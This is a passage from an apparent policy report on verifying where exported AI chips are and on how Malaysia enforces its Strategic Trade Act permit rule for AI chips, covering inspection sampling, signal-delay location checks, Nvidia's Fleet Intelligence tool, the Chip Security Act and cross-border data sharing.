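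A chipmaker has some advantages over BIS in inspecting customer sites. It knows which serial numbers it shipped, its engineers can recognise a fake server, and it can refuse spare parts and future orders to a customer who keeps its engineers out. Its staff need only the permission from the Malaysian government that any business visitor needs. Martin (2026) writes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will continue its own post-shipment verifications at customer sites.

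In the best-known case, Megaspeed, Nvidia eventually accounted for "substantially" all the chips. Nvidia has not published a site-by-site list, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those chips were in Malaysia or how many remained unaccounted for.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in what verification finds. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), contrasted Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's public claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" with US charges over Nvidia products, including GPUs allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. An outside auditor would have less reason to overlook diversion by a good customer. BIS recommends independent auditors as an alternative to suppliers' own visits, but it has no system for accrediting them. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays would also have a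 conflict of interest.

Inspecting a data centre by video is cheaper than visiting it. Staff carry a camera where the auditor directs, open the racks the auditor names and hold up a code to show that the video is live. Software that generates convincing video in real time has made this less reliable, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras with a built-in cryptographic identity and giving staff unpredictable instructions. They rate video inspection medium and physical inspection high.

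They also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate for inspection. Data centres already remove faulty GPUs (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs), so the extra work would be small. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so meeting a two-day deadline does not prove that a chip was in Malaysia when the request arrived. Requiring owners to use a large courier company, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would help because its tracking records show where a parcel was sent from. BIS would also need a register of who owns each chip, and none exists.

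### How many chips to check

An inspector need not check every chip. If the inspector picks serial numbers at random from a large fleet, the chance of finding nothing wrong is:

chance of a clean result = (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

If 5% of the chips are missing, the probability that 60 checks find every chip present is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the inspector would detect the loss about 95% of the time. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. The table applies this to a fleet of 70,000 chips, about the number that Speedmatrix ordered.

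| Share missing | Chips missing | Chance that 60 checks are all clean | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14,000 | Almost none | 14 |
| 5% | 3,500 | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 700 | 55% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 350 | 74% | 598 |

Checking 60 chips is enough to expose a company that diverts a large part of its stock, but not one that diverts a small part. If 350 chips were missing, an inspector who checked 60 would fail to detect the loss three times out of four. At US$32,000 each, the missing chips would be worth about US$11 million.

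The calculation assumes each check is independent. Smugglers take whole servers, so the eight chips in a server are nearly always all present or all missing. An inspector who reads 64 serial numbers by opening eight servers has made only eight independent checks. With 5% of servers missing, all eight sampled servers would be present 66% of the time. The inspector should sample 60 servers and read one chip in each.

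The arithmetic fails if the operator chooses the sample. An operator who has sold 3,500 chips still has 66,500 and can show the inspector 60 or 6,000 of those without risk. The operator also influences the sample, less obviously, when the inspector may enter only one hall or accepts the excuse that a requested server is "under repair". Every chip the operator fails to produce has to count as missing until someone sees it.

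An operator can deceive an inspector who only counts servers by moving the same machines between sites. Suppose it declares 500 servers at each of two sites but has only 500 in all. If the inspector visits one site on Monday and the other on Thursday, the operator can move the servers by lorry in between, and both counts will match the declaration. Recording serial numbers would reveal the repeats, unless the operator changes the labels. Verifying each running chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key is a stronger check. Visiting both sites on the same day also works. Surprise visits help too, because an operator with a month's notice can bring back machines it had lent elsewhere.

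All this depends on a correct list to draw from. BIS has export filings that record what suppliers shipped over the years, but US rules do not generally require data centres to keep a current inventory. Only a small group of specially approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For other data centres in Malaysia, the best list is probably the supplier's, which leaves out machines bought second-hand.

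### Locating a chip by signal delay

An inspection shows where a chip was on one day, whereas a check over the network could run every hour. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away it can be:

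greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 in empty space, and no signal can travel faster than the second speed. If a chip replies to a server within 2 milliseconds, the signal has had at most 1 millisecond to travel each way, so the chip is within 200 kilometres if the signal went through fibre and within 300 kilometres however it travelled. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Johor, and about 26 through a perfectly straight fibre.

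A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one proves little, because a busy network can delay a reply from the next building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes using several landmark servers to narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still calls the method relatively imprecise. A circle of 300 kilometres around Johor includes Singapore and part of Indonesia.

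That imprecision matters less in Malaysia than in northern Vietnam, which borders China. Hainan, an island off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Johor, so a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds to reply to a server in Johor. The server could reject replies that take longer than 10 milliseconds. That limit would rule out Hainan and the mainland but still leave time for the chip to compute its signature and for ordinary network delays.

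Avellar and Grunewald warn that users could falsify delays, making a chip seem farther away by sending its replies on a detour, or nearer by using a private fibre faster than the public internet. The private fibre would work only if the system converts delay to distance using typical internet speeds rather than the speed of light.

Stealing the chip's secret key would be more effective. An attacker who extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen can use a cheap computer in Johor to sign the replies, and their timing will match a chip in Johor. An attacker might also load older software with a known flaw onto the chip. The H100 seems to have protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges it probably not secure enough and says new chips could be needed. An attacker who controls a landmark server can make up the timings.

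Smugglers can more easily evade the method by never connecting the chip. A server in a crate cannot respond, so the method would not have detected the consignments at Kuala Lumpur airport. It becomes useful against diversion in transit only if every chip must report by a deadline after delivery and someone investigates those that do not. Some chips will miss the deadline because they are in warehouses waiting for a building to open.

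Developers have made a rudimentary version of the method work on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under US$1 million and the landmark servers US$2.5 million to US$12.5 million a year, roughly the price of one to four GB300 racks. No public test has shown how often the method would wrongly flag chips across thousands of sites.

### Nvidia's software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor GPUs across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). Use was optional, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud start-ups outside the United States to use the tool. The system uses signal delay and operating data sent by servers to check whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging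 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs worldwide, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The new requirement should quickly increase the number of GPUs monitored at companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. It gives Nvidia less influence over a buyer who orders through a reseller, wants no support and plans to ship the machines onward immediately. Gigabyte's unnamed Malaysian customer may have been such a buyer.

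Honest companies have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would install the software if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the US rules were "vilifying an entire region".

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Huizenga (2026), the act's House sponsor, drafted an amendment in June. The Senate's version would include the act, according to a July news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks as *Tech* (2026). Lawmakers were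 still negotiating in mid-November, and the final text was due in December.

The act would not necessarily require location checks by signal delay. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and let it choose among several kinds. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists these as inspections, company attestations and location signals. If Commerce chose attestations, the act would add little to the statements that buyers in Malaysia already sign. Rehman also points out that the text provides for "periodic" rather than random inspections. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, because an operator who can predict an inspection can prepare for it.

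The industry mainly objects that the technology is unproven. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a reporter's question about it. Eighteen days after the interview, Nvidia decided to impose its own location software on customers. This supports Foster's account that some form of tracking is feasible, but does not show that the method can withstand a determined attacker.

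Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a compulsory location function could give attackers a way into the systems the chips run. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). A kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, is far more dangerous than a function that only signs a number and returns it. Still, any code that responds to outside messages can contain flaws, and a flaw in a compulsory function would be in every exported chip.

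The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that chips already transmit data about temperature and power use, so adding location takes little technical change. It also says the signal-delay method protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. That is plausible for the basic exchange, which reveals a chip's identity and rough distance but none of the customer's data. A tool that also collects usage figures can reveal how busy a data centre is, and a Malaysian bank or ministry might reasonably object to an American company holding that information. Publishing the tool's code, as Nvidia does with Fleet Intelligence, lets customers check what data the software sends.

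Malaysia could be a good place to test the method. In October 2025, Cotton proposed that willing companies put anti-diversion software on chips bound for Malaysia, and that both governments clear those shipments through customs faster. Johor is far enough from China that the method can easily tell the two locations apart, and faster clearance would give operators something in return for taking part.

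### Remote users

Location checks cannot detect the remote access that the November 2026 rule restricts, because a chip in Johor responds to the check just as quickly whether its customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou. Counting serial numbers cannot detect it either. Investigators need the cloud company's records of who rented which machines and for how long.

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing those records. For each customer, the cloud company would calculate:

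computing work = peak speed × share of that speed used × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer that ran 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would have performed about 10^24 operations and used 720,000 GPU-hours. That is about a quarter of the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for the main training run of its V3 model. The auditor can compare the claimed hours with bills and electricity use, because a company that hides a customer's jobs still has to power the chips. The auditor cannot tell from the total whether those jobs trained a model or ran an exempt recommendation system.

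Because the November rule limits computing speed rather than total computation, an auditor must also find the largest number of chips that Chinese customers together have available at any one time. Allocation logs should show this, but an outside auditor needs the cloud company's consent to see them. BIS could make that consent a condition of a licence. The customer on the account may also be a reseller. A Singapore company with no Chinese parent could rent the chips and resell the time to a customer in Hangzhou, and the logs in Johor would contain only the Singapore company's name.

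Customers can also spread their work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. Otherwise, several operators could each pass an honest audit while together giving one Chinese company far more than 12 million TPP.

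## How Malaysia enforces its own permit rule

US inspectors can enter a Malaysian data centre only if the operator agrees, but Malaysian officers can search buildings and cargo and demand records without consent under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 (STA), the country's export-control law. In July 2025 the trade ministry, MITI, used the Act to introduce a permit rule for AI chips. The rule's legal basis is a section about weapons of mass destruction, but most AI chips that leave Malaysia have no obvious connection with those weapons.

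### A law prompted by nuclear smuggling

In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had made them for the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The company said it had not known what the parts were for, and Malaysian police accepted this. Malaysia had no general export-control law for such goods. It used a security law that allowed imprisonment without trial to detain a man whom police described as Khan's middleman.

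In 2004 the UN Security Council passed resolution 1540, which obliges every country to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. MITI's *Malaysia's Strategic Trade Control* (2020) cites the resolution as the international basis for the Strategic Trade Act, which Parliament passed in 2010.

The Act works mainly through a list of "strategic items", which the trade minister sets by an order in the official gazette. Anyone who wants to export or transship a listed item, or bring it through Malaysia in transit, needs a permit. The minister can also name restricted foreign users, who may receive goods only under a special permit, and prohibited ones, who may receive none. A MITI official called the Strategic Trade Controller runs the system with a small office, the Strategic Trade Secretariat.

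Customs officers, police, the maritime enforcement agency and the communications regulator can all enforce the Act. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) gave them access to any premises at all times and the power to open packages, demand passwords and recall an aircraft after it has left. They may search without a warrant if waiting for one would put the evidence at risk. Only the Public Prosecutor can approve a prosecution.

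Parliament softened the Act in 2017. End-use statements, in which applicants say what the goods are for, had been compulsory and became optional, according to Conventus Law (2017). MITI's *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall* (2017) shows that this change included goods in transit or transshipment, unless they needed a special permit or involved any of 13 restricted countries. Another amendment helps prosecutors. Goods now count as exported once customs has cleared them to leave or they are aboard an aircraft about to depart, so officers can prove the offence without letting the shipment go.

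### Directive 1/2025, step by step

On 14 July 2025 the Controller issued MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), which took effect the same day. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* explains what exporters should do. Together they set out this procedure:

1. The exporter checks the product's speed against the directive's annex, which covers chips, circuit boards and complete servers.
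2. If the product meets the thresholds, or the exporter can't tell, it fills in an AI chip assessment form.
3. It emails the form to the Secretariat at least 30 days before the goods move.
4. The Secretariat decides whether the shipment may go ahead and whether it needs a permit.
5. If it does, the exporter applies for one and attaches the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin.

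The speed thresholds are the same as the American ones, and the Malaysian code 3U090 corresponds to the US code 3A090. The directive exempts chips not meant for data centres, but only if their total processing performance (TPP) is below the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, is therefore covered, so distributors of gaming hardware, as well as cloud companies, may have to deal with the Secretariat.

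The permit rule also covers free zones, where both of the 2026 airport seizures took place. MITI tells exporters to watch for large orders from new or unknown companies, shell companies, orders for more chips than a data centre seems to need, and goods sent to a free zone with no clear onward destination.

The rule is less clear about whether a chip's origin matters. *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025), published in The Star, reported that MITI's announcement referred to chips "of United States origin". But TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so an exporter could honestly enter "Taiwan" as the country of origin on the form. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the directive itself is not limited to US-origin chips, so the origin should not affect whether the exporter has to notify MITI, though it does affect which government's re-export licence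 the exporter should attach.

That attachment makes Malaysia's permit depend partly on US licensing. A company that wants to send an H100 server from Johor to Shenzhen would need a US licence to complete its Malaysian application. For a shipment that needs no US licence, such as one to a Japanese university, the form requires the document only "if applicable".

The form has fields for the chip model, quantity, user, route and air waybill number, but none for serial numbers, the customs tariff code or the value of the goods. If someone later sees a server in Shanghai, they cannot use its serial number to trace it to a form at MITI. The missing tariff code also makes it harder to match forms with customs declarations, although MITI's *Announcements* (2025) records that since July 2024 the ministry has required exact codes in ordinary permit applications for listed goods.

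A factory can manage the 30-day notice period because it can file the form while it is still building the server. An owner that switches off a working server before filing would lose about US$11,500 in rent over the month, at US$2 per chip per hour, or 4.5% of the price of an eight-GPU machine. The notice period suits transit cargo badly, because a pallet may spend only a few hours in Kuala Lumpur and its forwarder often books the route only days before departure. Honest forwarders will probably use another airport, so a useful rule of thumb for customs is to inspect any AI server in transit without a form.

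### How far section 12 reaches

AI chips are not on the list of strategic items, so the directive relies on section 12 of the Act, a "catch-all" control that covers unlisted goods. Under the 2010 wording, anyone who knows, has reason to believe, or has been told by the authorities that an unlisted item "will or may be used for a restricted activity" must notify them before exporting it. MITI now also applies the section to transshipment and transit.

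A restricted activity is one that supports the development, production, use or storage of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. Taking part in transactions with people engaged in such work also counts. The directive repeats this definition and requires notice only from someone who knows of such a use or has reasonable grounds to suspect it.

MITI describes the rule in at least three ways, and the differences affect most commercial shipments. Under the directive, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to these weapons has nothing to report. The guideline calls for a form whenever a chip is fast enough, whatever the exporter knows about the user. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ministry said companies must obtain a permit before any high-performance US AI chip leaves Malaysia.

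| H100 server leaving Johor for | Notice under the directive's own test | Form under the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| A Japanese university | No | Yes |
| A Chinese shopping site | No, without grounds for suspicion | Yes |
| A Chinese army unit that flies surveillance drones | Arguable | Yes |
| A Chinese institute that designs nuclear warheads | Yes | Yes |
| Another company in the same industrial park | No | No |

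The army unit is a hard case because a surveillance drone is not a weapon of mass destruction. But China's armed forces also operate nuclear missiles, and if the army as a whole is the buyer, the sale is arguably a transaction with people engaged in a restricted activity. The same argument could cover a company that supplies the missile programme, even if it would use the servers to run its payroll. The argument would be hard to extend to every internet company in China.

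MITI has a reasonable argument for a broader reading. The section uses the words "may be used", and fast chips can help to simulate a nuclear explosion. The section also applies when the authorities have told the exporter of the risk, and MITI could argue that publishing the directive informed every exporter. But the directive kept the test of knowledge or suspicion, which would be unnecessary if publication alone had put every exporter on notice. A letter warning a particular company about a particular customer would give MITI a much stronger argument.

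Another weakness is that the Controller made the rule, although the Act gives the minister the power to put goods on the permit list. The Controller issued the directive under powers to handle permits and guide companies' screening, so a defendant could argue that the Controller cannot create a general permit requirement that the minister chose not to make. Malaysian lawyers also read the directive narrowly. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) describes its purpose as restricting chips that may be used in activities relating to weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie says it remains to be seen how closely MITI will examine other exports, including those to Chinese technology companies for AI.

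The Controller has also used section 12 this way for other goods. A December 2024 directive required 30 days' notice for ball bearings under the same test of knowledge or suspicion, and an August 2025 directive covered goods usable in nuclear work or missiles. Like the centrifuge parts of 2003, ball bearings are ordinary components that a few buyers want for weapons. Washington's concern about AI chips is much wider and includes conventional forces, intelligence work and surveillance, none of which is a restricted activity in itself.

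### Other grounds for a case

Malaysian prosecutors have easier ways to deal with smuggled servers. MITI warned in November 2026 that giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967. Someone who declares a server as "components" may commit that offence whoever the buyer is. Like Singapore's prosecutors, Malaysia's could build a case on the false declaration without addressing what the chips were for.

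A little-noticed provision in the 2010 text of the STA also lets officers treat any goods they find concealed on board a vehicle, ship or aircraft as strategic items. This makes a case easier to prosecute, because exporting a strategic item without a permit is an offence whether or not prosecutors can show a link to weapons. A court would have to decide whether a false label amounts to concealment, and the provision might not help with servers that officers find in a warehouse.

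Some AI servers may already be strategic items. Several of the directive's codes cover goods that are "specified in" the existing list and also exceed the speed thresholds, such as computers under the older entry 4A003. Exporters need a permit for any product that meets such an entry, regardless of what they suspect. Baker McKenzie advises them to check whether their products are already listed. MITI evidently did not think most AI servers met these entries, since it said in June 2025 that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods.

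The simplest remedy would be to put AI chips on the list. The minister can do this by gazette order, without Parliament amending the Act. In July 2025 MITI said it was reviewing the idea. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates the list's latest amendment to 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. A year after MITI announced the review, Malaysia's July 2026 notice to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, still describes AI chips as "unlisted strategic goods".

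MITI had also consulted companies in January 2025 on a broader revision of the Act. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* reports 33 proposed amendments, including one to the procedure for listing items. MITI hoped to bring the amendments into force on 1 January 2026. Judging by the WTO notice, the revision had probably not changed the status of AI chips by July, however far it had progressed.

### Permits, penalties and prosecutions

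MITI's statement of 13 November 2026 gave no figures for permits sought, granted or refused, which would be the most direct measure of whether companies obey the rule. Some of this information should be obtainable, because the Act requires the Controller to keep a register of permit holders and open it to the public, subject to conditions. The register would show who holds a permit, but not whom MITI refused or who submitted a form and was told they needed no permit. If the Malaysian factories that build AI servers for export had submitted hardly any forms, that would suggest exporters follow the directive's narrow test and ignore the guideline.

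The official statements include no conviction for exporting AI chips without a Malaysian permit, and customs had made no arrests when it announced the October seizure. Instead of prosecuting, officials can settle some STA offences for a payment with the Public Prosecutor's approval, under regulations made in 2022, as MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022) explains. They can also keep seized goods without convicting anyone. In the 2010 text, goods seized under the Act are forfeited if nobody claims them in writing within a month, and a smuggler who doesn't want to be identified may prefer to lose the servers. If an owner does claim the goods, the court may release them unless officials prove an offence, and the weakness of section 12 would then matter.

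The penalties depend on intent. In 2010 the Act set minimum sentences, but MITI now lists maximums.

| Offence under section 12 | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, or with knowledge | Up to 10 years in prison, RM10 million, or both | Up to RM20 million |
| Without intent or knowledge | Up to 5 years in prison, RM5 million, or both | Up to RM10 million |

The maximum fine of RM20 million (about US$5 million) is less than half the value of the servers that customs seized in October. Suppose a company pays RM49.5 million for such a consignment and can sell it in China for double, the top of Epoch AI's range for black-market prices. If officers catch the shipment, the company loses the servers and pays the maximum fine. It would still profit on average unless officers caught at least 42% of its shipments. Without the fine, the break-even rate would be 50%, so the fine deters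 far less than the loss of the goods. Prison could deter the people involved more, but only those within reach of a Malaysian court. Raising the chance of an inspection would probably deter smuggling more than raising the fine.

The Act presumes directors guilty of their company's offence unless they prove that they did not know of it and took proper care. MITI has also told freight forwarders that the directive makes them legally liable. Holding forwarders liable is sensible because they often handle the goods in Malaysia while the owner is abroad.

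### Who imports the chips?

Malaysia's controls apply when chips leave the country. A company needs no permit to import AI chips, and data centres don't have to tell regulators who uses the chips. MITI therefore has no record of imported chips to check exports against. If a company imports 500 servers and quietly sends 100 of them to China, no form records either shipment.

On 1 December 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked in parliament how Washington could expect Malaysia to enforce the new rules when Malaysia did not know who was importing the chips. He said he had asked the United States to "give us a list". CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that officials were struggling because they lacked proper records of chip customers. The News International reported that Malaysia could use the list to track shipments in a public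 registry.

Johari's complaint describes the records fairly, but Malaysia has the legal power to collect better ones without Washington's help. Under section 51 of the Act, MITI can send a notice to anyone it reasonably believes has information relevant to enforcement, and a person who refuses to answer risks a fine of up to RM1 million or two years in prison. MITI could ask data-centre landlords for the names of their tenants, and the tenants for serial numbers and invoices. Customs could search its import declarations for consignments of servers above a certain value per kilogram and then ask each importer what they contained.

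Section 51 covers only information relevant to enforcing the STA, so a company that never exports anything could object to a general census of chips. Malaysia would also struggle to compel an answer from Nvidia in California. An import permit, or a duty to register AI servers on arrival, would be more straightforward. Either would add a step for honest importers, but they already have to fill in customs papers, and since 19 November 2026 most of their suppliers have needed a US licence.

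The American list could also be less complete than Johari hopes. US export filings mainly cover goods that leave the United States, while many AI servers come from Taiwan. Before November 2026 most of these needed no US licence, so BIS would have had no application to look up. It could ask Nvidia and the server makers, but Nvidia often sells to manufacturers and distributors and may not know the final buyer. For shipments since 19 November, BIS should have licence applications and monthly reports from suppliers. US law keeps licence information confidential, so BIS could send names from it to Kuala Lumpur only if the Commerce Secretary decided that releasing them was in the national interest.

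### The inquiries into Speedmatrix

Malaysian officials began investigating the diversion of Nvidia chips long before Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, became well known. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) cites an earlier statement by Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail that police had been investigating alleged diversion since April 2025, two months after the raids in Singapore and three months before the permit rule. That date is equally consistent with an inquiry into the servers in Singapore's fraud case and one into Speedmatrix.

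The public record on Speedmatrix itself is mostly from November 2026:

| Date | Official position |
|---|---|
| 13 November | MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and is checking with customs whether their chips left Malaysia |
| 18 November | Johari seeks US clarification and promises to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects |
| 19 November | Deputy minister Sim Tze Tzin tells parliament that Malaysia will review shipments under its own law |
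| 24 November | Malaysia urges data centres to cut ties with the seven companies that Washington has blacklisted |
| 1 December | Johari tells parliament that Malaysia lacks the importers' names |

Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) noted that MITI, in its denial, did not disclose what the companies had supposedly been cleared of. MITI did say that its officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, that these were routine checks and not an endorsement, and that companies should not misrepresent their dealings with government agencies. It would be useful to know whether the officials counted the servers or wrote down serial numbers, because such a record could now show whether machines have left since.

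If Speedmatrix or anyone else sent AI servers out of Malaysia before 14 July 2025, the directive did not apply to those exports. Customs could still look for false declarations, and prosecutors could try using section 12 alone if they had evidence of a link to weapons. Speedmatrix recorded its order for 249 GB300 racks in July 2025, so if those racks arrived in Malaysia, they could hardly have left before the directive took effect. Many of its older H100 servers could have left earlier. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

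It is unclear how binding the instruction about the blacklisted companies is. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reported on 24 November that the government was preparing an advisory. Goh (2026), in *US AI chip blacklist*, wrote the same day that Malaysia was urging operators to cut ties. A week later, The News International used both "asked" and "ordered", and said the instruction covered hosting, leasing and any other business. The STA regulates exports and related dealings, so it gives the government no obvious power to order a landlord to evict a tenant. But the government approves data-centre projects and can cause problems for an operator that ignores it, so an advisory may be enough. The instruction also goes further than the US listing, which does not in itself stop a landlord from renting space to Speedmatrix.

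Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the 117 are approved projects, some of which are still under construction. Johari said he would inform them of the new US rules once Washington had officially communicated the requirements, which suggests that Malaysia had not received a full briefing by the day before the rule took effect.

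Malaysia's official position on foreign controls is less cooperative than these steps imply. MITI says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the US chip rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). An official who finds a server bound for China therefore has to identify a breach of Malaysian law rather than of the American rule, even though the directive asks for the American licence.

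### Staff and training

The Secretariat has to judge whether an unfamiliar company's chips might end up in a weapons programme, and it appears, from MITI's notices, to have modest resources for doing so. It held an online briefing on the AI chip directive in August 2025 and a one-day workshop that October, run with a US State Department programme on export control and border security. The workshop had 40 places for the logistics and semiconductor industries. An earlier course for forwarders, in August 2024, had 52 places, with one person per company.

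The Controller's post has changed hands often. The fifth holder left in November 2023, the sixth served less than nine months, and the seventh, Vimala Murugan, signed the AI chip directive a year after her appointment. Each new Controller has to learn a technical subject, although the sixth went on to head MITI's Washington office, where that experience should be useful.

The Secretariat handles AI chip forms by email, whereas ordinary permits go through an online system. Email works for a few dozen forms a month. If every exporter of fast gaming cards and every server factory in Johor followed the guideline, officials would spend much of their time on shipments that pose no danger. Companies with an approved compliance programme can apply for permits that cover several shipments, which reduces the burden, but MITI decides on these case by case.

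Customs officers have to decide which of thousands of boxes to open, rather than assess a buyer's links to a weapons programme. Training in recognising AI servers would help, since an officer who knows what eight large GPUs look like can spot a false description at once. The two airport finds show that officers can do this at least sometimes. The number of server consignments they opened in a year, and the share that matched their papers, would be a better measure of how well they do it. It would also help to know how many officers work in the free zones, and whether they can check MITI's forms against an air waybill while the cargo is still on the ground.

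### What three governments would have to share

Malaysia said in November 2026 that it was working with Singapore and the United States to strengthen safeguards. The three countries hold different records of the same trade.

| Record | Main holder | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and first buyers | Nvidia and the server makers | Who bought a particular machine |
| Buyers' statements about end use | Suppliers, and Singapore's police for the fraud case | What the buyer promised |
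| Exports from Singapore to Malaysia | Singapore Customs | When a consignment left and who received it |
| Imports into Malaysia and exports from it | Malaysian customs | Whether declared goods arrived and left again |
| AI chip forms and permits | MITI | Whether the exporter notified Malaysia |
| US licences and reports since November 2026 | BIS | Which new chips should be in Malaysia |

Suppose Singapore's police want to know what happened to the 917 servers that Aperia allegedly sold on. If Singapore's export declarations show that some went to a Malaysian company, Malaysian officers can ask the company to produce them and check their serial numbers against those supplied by the server makers. Without the serial numbers, the company could show the officers other machines. Customs can also search for later exports in the company's name. If the servers are gone and no export declaration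 exists, the police have a strong lead.

Singapore has already found the first of these steps difficult. In November it complained that Super Micro had given it limited help. By then, its requests to US investigators had also produced little in 14 months, although Singapore has brought charges and wants evidence for a trial. The investigators may have been protecting their own criminal case, since sharing a suspect's records can alert the suspect. Even so, Malaysia has reason to doubt that it will get a quick answer to its request for a list.

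Malaysia's STA makes information collected under it confidential, but officials may disclose it for national security, the national interest or the purposes of another law. The Controller may also seek help from any government. An agreement that named a contact in each country and set a deadline for replies would help more than new legal powers.

The Gigabyte case would require help from a fourth government, Taiwan's. Taiwanese authorities can ask Gigabyte to name the Malaysian customer that bought the racks, and pass the name to the Malaysian government. MITI could then check whether the customer ever submitted a form, and customs could ask the customer where the racks are.

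## Do the controls work without Malaysian enforcement?

The United States can restrict the supply of new AI chips to Malaysia whatever Malaysian officials do. It has much less power over chips that are already there, because only Malaysian officers can open a crate at Kuala Lumpur airport. Critics who argue that controls on a hub fail without the hub's help are therefore right about intercepting chips already in Malaysia, but not about restricting new supply.

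| Tool | What it needs from Malaysia | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US licence for new shipments | Nothing | Chips already in the country |
| Entity List | Nothing | Companies that BIS has not identified |
| Refusal by Nvidia or a server maker | Nothing | Machines that a customer resells |
| End-use check | Permission to visit | Warehouses and undeclared sites |
| Cargo inspection | Officers and a decision to search | Boxes that nobody opens |
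| Prosecution | Investigators, prosecutors and courts | Owners who stay abroad |

### Stopping chips before they ship

Within a week of the US rule taking effect on 19 November 2026, Nvidia had reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

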